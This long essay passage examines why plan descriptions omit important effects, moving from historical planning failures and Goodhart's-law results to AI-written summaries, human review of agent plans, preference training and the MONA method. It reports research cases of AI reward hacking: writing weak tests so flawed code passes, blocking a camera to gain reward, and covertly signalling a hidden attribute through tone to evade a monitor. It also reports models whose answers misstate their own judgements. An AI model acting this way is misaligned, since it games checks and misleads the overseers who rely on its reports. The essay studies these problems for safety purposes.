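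Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing failures, compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same tree, although the groups were too small to put much weight on the difference. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

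Readers might make this mistake for three reasons. They may find it hard to think of causes that nobody has mentioned. They may put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches, since many faults could fit under more than one. Or they may trust the author to have listed everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three and found that the main reason was difficulty thinking of the missing causes. Ambiguous categories made the mistake worse, but trust in the author explained none of it. If that holds outside the laboratory, making approvers more suspicious of whoever wrote the plan would not help them much, because they would still have to think of what is missing.

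The correct answers in the table are other people's estimates, not records of breakdowns. The participants in these experiments were judging a familiar machine and had nothing to approve, so the percentages cannot be applied directly to a minister or to a developer reading a coding agent's plan. Still, the Ministry of Food's revision of the groundnut estimates resembles the experiments. Officials saw that the mission had been too hopeful and corrected its figures in the right direction, but only by a quarter, and the crops eventually cost several times what they were worth.

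A list can also include every part of a system and still leave out how the parts affect one another. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, whose five emergency cooling systems were supposed to be independent. Their control cables ran close together, and one fire damaged all five systems. An inspector who checked the systems one at a time could have approved each of them.

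### Space, interest and the approver's questions

Writers leave things out for at least three reasons, and the records of a single failure may not show which one applied. The simplest is limited space, as with Costa's five cards, which could not hold everything about a city. If space were the only problem, writers would drop good news as readily as bad, and a longer document would restore much of what was missing. Limited space explains little about the groundnut scheme, because the mission's published report included several pages on soil types and so had room for a sentence about the governor's advice.

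Information is also lost because the plan's author wants approval. The United Africa Company proposed the groundnut scheme, one of its managers sat on the mission that assessed the scheme, and the government then hired the company to run the first year. Wakefield and Rosa wrote the report on whether the plan would work, then defended the plan in Whitehall. None of this shows that they hid what they knew. Wakefield had 18 years of experience in Tanganyika and may have sincerely believed that machines would overcome the difficulties. But an enthusiast can leave out the same facts as a dishonest salesman, and an author who has to win over several departments has little reason to give them new grounds for objecting.

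If this motive is at work, the omissions should mostly favour the plan. The known omissions from the groundnut scheme do, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians of a famous failure search the archives for warnings that turned out to be right. They have much less reason to record mistaken warnings, or any good news that the mission also left out.

The third reason is that people answer the questions their approvers ask and leave out whatever does not bear on those questions. British ministers wanted to know how much fat they could get, how soon and at what price. Samuel calculated his acreage from the world fat shortage, not from a survey of land where groundnuts would grow. Technical experts at the Colonial Office later blamed "extreme Ministerial pressure" for the failure. They had their own reputation to protect, but the haste is well documented. In Lesotho the question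 was what a development agency could usefully pay for, and mine wages were irrelevant to that.

Even an honest author with unlimited space can fail to tell an approver what matters if the approver asks the wrong question. A pilot farm of a few hundred acres at Kongwa would have shown within a season or two how hard the roots were to clear and how unreliable the rain was. But the ministers had asked for margarine for Britain by 1950, which a farm that size could not have supplied.

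## When does an omission make the chosen plan worse?

Every plan description leaves something out, and often this does no harm. An approver usually chooses among several plans, so the effect of an omission depends on how the omitted part varies between them. If the plans with the best descriptions tend to be the worst in ways the descriptions omit, choosing by description can be worse than choosing at random.

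### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose that V is the part of a plan's value that its description covers, and H is the part it omits. Both are relative to the average plan, so a total of 0 is what a random draw would give. V has a standard deviation of 1, H has a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is r. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and rise or fall together along a straight line on average, then a plan with one more unit of V has rs more units of H. The expected total value of the plan with the highest V is therefore:

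E[V + H] = E[V](1 + rs)

E[V] is the expected described value of the winning plan, about 1.54 for the best of 10 plans and 2.51 for the best of 100.

| Correlation r | Spread s | 1 + rs | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.85 | 6.27 |
| 0 | any | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.77 | −1.25 |

When r is 0, the winning plan is on average exactly as good as its description suggests, however much the description omits. But with s at 3, an approver who sees only the descriptions of ten plans can expect a total of about 1.54, compared with about 4.87 for someone who can see both parts of each plan. The plan with the best description also has about a 30 percent chance of turning out worse than average.

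In the last row, each unit of described value brings an omitted loss of one and a half units. Comparing 100 plans then gives a worse result than comparing 10, because a wider search finds a plan with a more extreme V. This reversal happens only when rs is below −1, which requires the omitted part to vary more than the described part, since a correlation can't be lower than −1. If a description covers most of what matters, its omissions may still make the choice less good, but under these assumptions they can't make a wider search harmful.

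Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reached an equivalent formula, in different notation, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They call the effect benign when pursuing the measure still improves the real goal, even though the two become less correlated among the top scorers. Their proof requires the goal to vary more than the gap between the goal and the measure, which here means that rs is above −0.5. The example with r at −0.5 and s at 3 fails that condition, because the variance is 7 for the total value and 9 for the gap.

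*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak when the gap between the measure and the goal follows a normal distribution, but can be serious when extreme gaps are more common. In the second case, selecting fewer than about the top 14 percent of candidates can be counterproductive even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

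Even errors that average out to zero can make a search fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which the score is accurate for very good and very bad options but has large random errors for middling ones, so the highest scores go mostly to middling options with lucky errors. The paper says the winner's true value approaches 0 as the search becomes more demanding, though by its own numbers the limit should be 1 standard deviation. Either way, the search eventually stops finding better options.

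### When gains and losses are linked

The benefits a summary describes and those it omits are likely to be negatively correlated when both depend on the same soil, time or money. China's grain quotas are the clearest case. After the harvest, each tonne of grain a village delivered left it one tonne less to eat, so a plan judged only by deliveries scored highest when it left the least food. If Scott is right about the German forests, the first spruce crop used fertility that the second would have needed.

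The correlation can also be positive. Ghana's yaws campaign aimed to cure infections, and schooling also improved in the districts where yaws had been worst. A description that listed only the effect on infections would have understated the plan's benefits.

Plans differ in design quality and in how they divide a limited resource. A well-designed irrigation scheme may produce more rice and waste less water, which raises the correlation between yield and water savings. But if every plan under consideration already uses its water efficiently, growing more rice requires taking water from something else. A good record among ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about plans from a very capable planner, who will already have found the improvements that require no trade-off.

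*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this problem into a definition of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. The definition requires the score to correlate with the true objective under some ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when the behaviour that maximizes the score does worse on the true objective than the ordinary behaviour. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), describes a method that keeps a system closer to the ordinary behaviour when the correlation is weak.

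### An AI system with an incomplete objective

The best-known formal result on such omissions in AI comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps increasing the objective's value for as long as it can.

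They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the value of a state is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. If the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the results might develop like this:

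| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective improves the results at first, and they are the best possible partway through. Someone who checked them at that point would have good reason to let the machine continue.

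The final loss is modest here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases without this limit and identifies when *every* incomplete objective eventually pushes the total below any given level. Roughly, two conditions must hold. First, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each further gain is worth less for the resources it uses. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough to bring the total down that far. How far it can fall matters a great deal in practice, because a dull street in Brasília is a much less severe outcome than a village without food.

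Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. The person can also keep replacing the objective with one that lists whatever matters most at the time, which works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Both remedies are demanding because it is hard to protect an attribute that nobody has thought to list.

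Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that rewards outcomes regardless of how they are achieved produces a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A coding agent that did nothing would leave an electricity grid running as well as before, and one that acted at random would probably struggle to get a change accepted. With the right limit on its capabilities, the system can be both useful and safe, much like the content recommender when it stops partway.

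Mentioning every attribute does not guarantee safety either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's criticism that an objective can be too simple without leaving any attribute out. They then examine objectives that include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, its best choice is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The World Bank's report on Lesotho had a similar fault, since it mentioned the migrants' wages but gave them little weight in the recommendation.

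Cross and colleagues prove that dangerous objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. In another example, an AI system controls two railway switches with four settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. This system would pass a test that tolerates one wrong answer in four. But in a related proof, they construct the bad objective by adding a narrow spike at the worst possible state, and they acknowledge that it isn't particularly natural.

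Some evidence suggests that harmful links arise in real systems. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports that the reward models it examined, which score language models' answers, rarely made extreme errors. If those errors were also independent of an answer's true quality, stronger optimization should not have made the answers worse. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models did make answers worse. The likely explanation is that the answers with the most inflated scores also tended to be worse.

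### Paying only for what is measured

So far we have treated r as fixed for the plans on offer, but it can change once authors learn how approvers choose. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. In 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher giving students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating.

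In the model, the effect of a bonus depends on whether doing one task makes another harder or easier. If time spent on basic skills makes it harder to teach reasoning, the tasks are substitutes (negative r), and a bonus for basic skills draws effort away from reasoning. A larger bonus for the measured task is worthwhile when the tasks are complements (positive r), meaning that teaching one makes it easier to teach the other.

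In an extreme version, a builder renovates a house, and the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. Work done without any care is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides it between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the best contract has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable. This result depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes for the builder. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a reward for one does not take time from the other.

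Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents. They prove that an agent which responds at least partly to its score will put too little effort into whatever the score leaves out. The resulting loss can be small if the agent still gives the omitted work some weight. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important tasks, and each task yields the square root of the effort it receives. An even split produces a total of 14.1. If the agent gives the unmeasured task half the weight of the measured one, it splits its effort 80 to 20 and produces 13.4, a loss of 5 percent. An agent that cared only about the score would produce 10, a loss of 29 percent. Wang and Huang also note that an unmeasured quality suffers less when effort on a measured one improves both.

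### Why interactions are expensive to report

The omitted value H includes interaction effects, which are easy to leave out because there are so many of them. A plan with 20 measures has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). Listed ten to a page, these combinations would fill 133 pages, and somebody would also have to find out what each one does. Anyone who tries to draw a city faces the same difficulty with Alexander's overlapping groups.

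Wang and Huang make a similar argument about AI agents that use tools. An evaluator has to check each tool and each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs of 20 tools interact, there are 210 things to check, and an evaluator who only tests each tool separately covers fewer than 10 percent of them. If only one pair in ten interacts, there are 39 things to check, and the same evaluator covers just over half. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, if the share of interacting pairs stays constant and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

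Herbert Simon gave a reason in 1962 to doubt that the share stays constant. He thought that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts have strong internal connections and only weak connections to each other. If each part interacts strongly with only four others, 20 parts have 40 important pairs, and 100 parts have 200 out of 4,950 possible pairs. A short description can then cover most of what matters.

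Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The rooms are well insulated from each other, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures in the building will change. After several days, the rooms will also be at nearly the same temperature.

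The example also shows that weak connections matter in the long run, as the link between soil and timber did in Scott's account of the spruce forests. Simon noted that an outline has no natural place for relations between details under different headings, so these relations tend to get lost. He also allowed that systems may seem hierarchical partly because people have trouble noticing the ones that are not. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, calls Simon's picture of social life significantly incomplete because it leaves out later work on complex adaptive systems.

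Many weak interactions can also add up. Suppose that 20 measures are each worth 1 unit, and every pair has an interaction effect of size 0.1. If the effects are positive or negative at random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about plus or minus 1.4. If all of them are negative, they add up to −19 and leave a total gain of only 1. This could happen if every measure needed farm labour in the same month. A planner could still describe the problem briefly, without listing the pairs, by comparing the total labour needed with the number of available workers.

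### Telling the two situations apart

An approver can often check for a shared resource before the work starts. The description should state how much land, water, labour and money the plan uses in total, and who uses them now. If the plan takes nothing from anyone outside it, it lacks the most obvious cause of a negative correlation. Rice farmers in Bali would still have been in trouble, though, because their fields shared pests as well as water.

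Past plans provide a more direct test. For each completed plan, someone can compare the value in the original description with what later happened to the things it omitted. If the omitted effects are plotted against the described value, the slope of the best-fitting line estimates rs. A slope of −0.3 would mean that omitted losses cancel 30 percent of the described gains, so the approver should discount the descriptions but still choose by them. A slope below −1 would mean that the approver should stop choosing by them. Approvers carried out only the better-looking plans, which doesn't bias the estimate as long as the relationship is a straight line, but does leave little evidence about plans that look far better than any before them.

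The test also requires losses that appear soon enough to measure. It would work for street life in a new town or the care a builder takes, but a forester would have to wait for the second crop of trees. Where losses may come late and could be too severe to tolerate, as with a food supply, a good average over past plans offers little protection.

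## Do AI-written summaries of plans lose the same things?

People wrote the documents that described Brasília and the groundnut scheme to those who approved them. Language models now write many such documents, including the plans that coding agents show to developers. These summaries can state something false or leave out something true. Researchers have mostly studied false statements, because they can check each statement against the source.

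A summary can leave out an isolated fact, a qualification or an interaction effect. A summary of the new rice programme in Bali might omit the area of the terraces. It might describe the new rice as pest-resistant but omit that it resists only one pest. Or it might leave out that one farmer's planting date affects how many pests reach his neighbour's fields. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be factually supported and still drop a condition that the source's meaning depends on. Researchers have measured the loss of facts and qualifications in some detail, but have hardly looked at the loss of interaction effects.

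### Facts missing from medical summaries

The best measurements come from medicine, where hospitals already use language models to summarize patients' records and clinicians can check the results. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 false statements, so checking only for false statements would have missed most of the errors. In an earlier evaluation of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, 47 percent had omissions and 42 percent had false statements. The two evaluations counted errors differently, so they do not prove that newer models make fewer false statements but omit as much as before.

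Lin and colleagues trained a detector on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover in the summary of the stay. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 admissions, and two clinicians reviewed the detector's ten most likely omissions from each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The true number could be higher because the clinicians judged only those ten. The study did not review doctors' summaries in the same way.

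The detector also learned from clinicians, so it can find the information they usually include but not what they usually leave out. A similar detector trained on the reports of Prussian foresters would have treated leaf fodder as something that does not belong in a summary.

Human-written notes are far from complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of its two collections, missing facts made up 56 percent of the discrepancies. A companion audit of 565 notes written by three commercial AI products found a verified failure in 31.3 percent of them, most often missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. The two sets of notes were judged by different standards, so the results cannot show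 whether people or machines omit more.

Fox and colleagues also tested whether a second AI model could catch the omissions. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one flawed copy, and tried eight designs of AI judge. When the flawed copy contained added or altered material, the judges gave it a lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When it was missing a fact, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, and guessing would give 50. Fox and colleagues think this is because a model asked whether anything is missing has no text to check. Their most sensitive method listed the facts in the transcript first and then looked for each one in the note, but it caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions. In an experiment by other researchers, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be limited to AI judges.

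### Findings that lose their limits

The largest study of lost qualifications is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those studied, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

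| Model | Broad conclusions after a plain request | Broad conclusions after a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy usually made the problem worse. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Other changes were much less serious, but a summary still counted as broader if it said that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats where the abstract said it "did not".

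Peters and Chin-Yee also used summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the original articles to have broad conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the specialists' summaries. This is a demanding comparison because the specialists were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

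Newer models have replaced all ten, and there seems to be no published repeat on the newer ones, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems. Human authors drop qualifications too. In one clinician-written note that Fox and colleagues examined, a doctor's remark that he thought the patient had "a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. This is an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

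### What current models can identify but do not report

A model may omit something because it failed to detect it, or it may detect something and not report it. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, separated these two cases in models current in late 2026. He took 40 research questions from papers that a conference had just accepted, so earlier work had presumably not answered them. He asked each model in the ordinary way whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, he gave the model the papers it had found and asked for a plain yes or no.

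OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 percent of the questions to be unstudied when it had to choose, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Most of the rest acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier papers as having done most of the research. All six leading systems that Zyskind tested showed a gap of at least 30 percentage points between their judgements and their ordinary answers. Across a wider group of 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

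The models could also identify most of their exaggerations. Three of them made 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered one of the new questions, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. He then used a template to build answers from Astra's own judgements and checks, and the share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8 to 95 percent.

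A simple tendency to oversell could explain why Peters and Chin-Yee's models made findings sound more general than they were, but not why Zyskind's models made new research sound less new than it was. Zyskind's models were also answering questions about research, not summarizing plans, so we don't yet know whether they would leave out a known drawback when summarizing a proposal.

The results leave room for optimism about what a model can notice, and *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives some further support. In the teams it describes, a person working with several AI agents introduced 21 of the recorded errors. The person was the first to catch 2 of them, and other team members, apparently all AI agents, caught the other 19. The records cannot include errors that everyone missed. Still, a model that reads a whole irrigation plan might well point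 out that the planting schedule will spread pests, if someone asks it to look for such effects.

### People who review an agent's plan

If the model's output omits a problem, the approver has to find it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. Its 248 participants received six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in a simulated environment. An agent drew up a plan for each task and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

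Three of the six plans were flawed. The table gives the share of participants who trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, with the range across the four groups:

| Task | Agent's original plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 11–27% |
| Paying a credit card bill | flawed | 11–21% |
| Booking a television repair | flawed | 3–10% |
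| Setting an alarm | sound | 80–97% |
| Booking flights | sound | 82–90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | sound | 75–85% |

Participants were right about 50 percent of the time overall, the same score they would have gotten by trusting all six original plans without reading them.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing raised the rate of correct results on the currency task from zero to 10–13 percent. The original plan for that task had put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one. But participants also damaged sound plans, and correct results on the alarm task fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent.

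Even with a correct plan for the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. The agent succeeded only 6 percent of the time when nobody could edit the plan or intervene, compared with 23 percent when people could correct it as it worked.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long obsolete, so its success rates can't be used to judge current agents. People may still trust plausible plans as the participants did, and later experiments found similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in a record of an agent's steps. An interface that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but hardly more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the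 output, but not in ways that would have exposed the hidden defects. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

An experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (2026) included something close to an interaction effect. An agent was supposed to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out the old ones. Each step looked reasonable, but the connection between them was missing. Participants had difficulty seeing this mistake in the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the agent's workflow revealed it.

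Some plan formats have little room for such connections. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning feature for Microsoft Excel that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level details so that people could easily read and edit the plan. Seven steps form 21 pairs, and no step is an obvious place to describe how two others affect each other. The 24 participants preferred working with the plans to working without them, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different. The feature also asked people questions before it wrote the plan, which may have brought out some knowledge that the plan did not show.

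### How often people say yes

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39 percent of plans. That is about twice the rejection rate in the deployed system cited by Felder and colleagues, and it suggests that many people read the plans they get. But a rejection may only mean that the developer wanted a different approach, and Anthropic does not report how many approved plans had serious faults.

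Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company was explaining why it had made that check the default, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Even so, most testers approved a dangerous command that was in plain view, and an approver who reads a summary has the harder job of noticing what the summary leaves out.

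### Training on what readers prefer

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give more of the preferred kind of answer, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose that a model can write two summaries of the same irrigation plan. They are identical except that one mentions that the wells may run dry. In a standard simplified account of this training, the model ends up with:

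odds of omitting the wells = original odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Here q is the share of raters who prefer the summary without the wells, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally wrote both versions equally often, q is 60 percent and β is 0.1, the odds of leaving out the wells become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model then omits them about 98 percent of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the summary that included them. Training usually stops short of this limit, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model, even if no one intends to hide a problem.

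The formula also works in the other direction. If 60 percent of raters prefer the summary that mentions the wells, the model will mention them about 98 percent of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what raters prefer, and the evidence on that is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters reward confident and widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert reviewers valued added cautions, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a definitive conclusion. Some took an "absence of errors and omissions" as a sign that AI had written a summary.

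Raters can reward a warning only if they see why it matters. Experts interviewed for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) thought that subtle omissions could be as harmful as major ones, because the answer still appears informative enough. People may also misjudge what helps them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most. Participants thought that questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful, so a developer who trained a model on their opinions would have chosen the less effective questions.

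### MONA: approval instead of results

Developers can also train an agent on the results of its actions, but this can lead to reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose using approval to prevent this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA score a step differently:

ordinary score = immediate reward + expected later rewards

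MONA score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick whose benefit comes several steps later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small experiments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it scored lower during training but wrote programs that did better on separate tests. In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and collect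 the reward for two boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application as a summary without the applicant's nationality, then used only that summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone. One Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the summary described as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, the model gave the same figures but warned that the margin was extremely low. With MONA, nationality had no noticeable effect on the decisions.

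The model wrote these summaries for its own next step, not for a human official. But the experiment shows that training on results can change what a summary emphasizes while leaving its figures correct.

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Suppose an overseer thinks a familiar step is worth 6 points to the rest of a project and an unfamiliar one is worth 2. If they are really worth 5 and 9, the agent takes the familiar step and loses 4 points. But if the unfamiliar step only appears to be worth 9 because it blocks a camera, and is really worth nothing, the agent gains 5 points by taking the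 familiar step instead.

MONA also doesn't correct an overseer who is sincerely wrong. South Australia's foresters burned the debris after each harvest. An agent that learned from their approval would have done the same, while one that learned from the growth of the second crop could have discovered that burning was a mistake. Adding such results to the approval is not a simple fix, because when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the agent went back to signalling nationality.

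The agent still has a reason to make each step *look* good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting it explain its actions before the overseer scores them may make such manipulation more likely. A plan summary is such an explanation. MONA can stop an agent from preparing a deception over many steps, but it does not protect against a single persuasive summary. Its developers do not recommend it for current systems, whose failures they consider limited and usually detectable.

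### A test of lost interaction effects

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI-written summaries of plans lose interaction effects more often than isolated facts, or whether writing for an approver makes the loss worse. A test could follow the example of Fox and colleagues, who knew exactly which fact was missing from each note. It could use 40 plans for irrigation schemes, street layouts and software changes. Specialists would build four interaction effects, four qualifications and four isolated facts into each plan, all matched for importance. Half of each kind would favour the plan and half would count against it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) could help with the qualifications, since it describes how to write test documents full of phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval", whose loss changes the meaning.

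Models and human specialists would then summarize each plan in 50, 200 and 800 words. For half of the summaries, the researchers would give no purpose, and for the other half they would explain that an official will use the summary to decide whether to approve the plan. In a separate session, they would ask each model to list the interaction effects in the full plan, much as Zyskind asked for a separate judgement. An effect that a model lists but leaves out of its summary would count as unwritten, and one that it cannot list even when asked would count as unknown to the model.

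An interaction effect is harder to fit into a summary because the summary has to mention both parts of the plan and connect them. If a summary has a 60 percent chance of keeping each part, independently of the others, it has a 36 percent chance of keeping both parts of a pair. If it explains the connection in half of those cases, 18 percent of the interaction effects survive. A low survival rate would therefore not prove that models selectively omit interaction effects. The researchers would have to record separately whether the two parts survived and whether the connection did.

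To test the influence of approval, they would compare the two kinds of request. Suppose neutral summaries keep 40 percent of the unfavourable interaction effects and summaries for an official keep 20 percent, while both keep favourable effects equally often. Limited space could not explain that difference, because the summaries are the same length. If favourable and unfavourable effects disappeared at the same rate, space or difficulty would be the more likely cause. People who know the list of effects should do the counting, because AI judges are poor at detecting omissions.

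In the second half of the test, reviewers would read one of the summaries, ask as many questions as they liked and then approve or reject the plan. An interaction effect can reach the decision because the summary includes it or because a reviewer asks about it:

share reaching the decision = s + (1 − s)a

Here s is the share of effects that survive in the summary, and a is the share of the missing effects that reviewers ask about. If s is 20 percent and a is 10 percent, reviewers consider only 28 percent of the effects when they decide. The fault-tree experiment suggests that a will be low, since its participants had trouble thinking of causes that nobody had mentioned. A control group would read the full plans, because some reviewers might overlook the effects even there. Some of the plans should also be good, so that reviewers cannot do well by rejecting everything.

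Invented plans can contain only effects that specialists already know about. Real projects with known outcomes would be more convincing, but they would have to be obscure, because the failures of Brasília and the groundnut scheme are probably in any current model's training data.

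## How can an approver reach what the summary leaves out?

A careful reader could find some of what a summary omits in the full plan. Only the people on the site know other parts. Nobody knows the rest until somebody carries out part of the plan and watches what happens, so much of the older advice to planners is about starting small.

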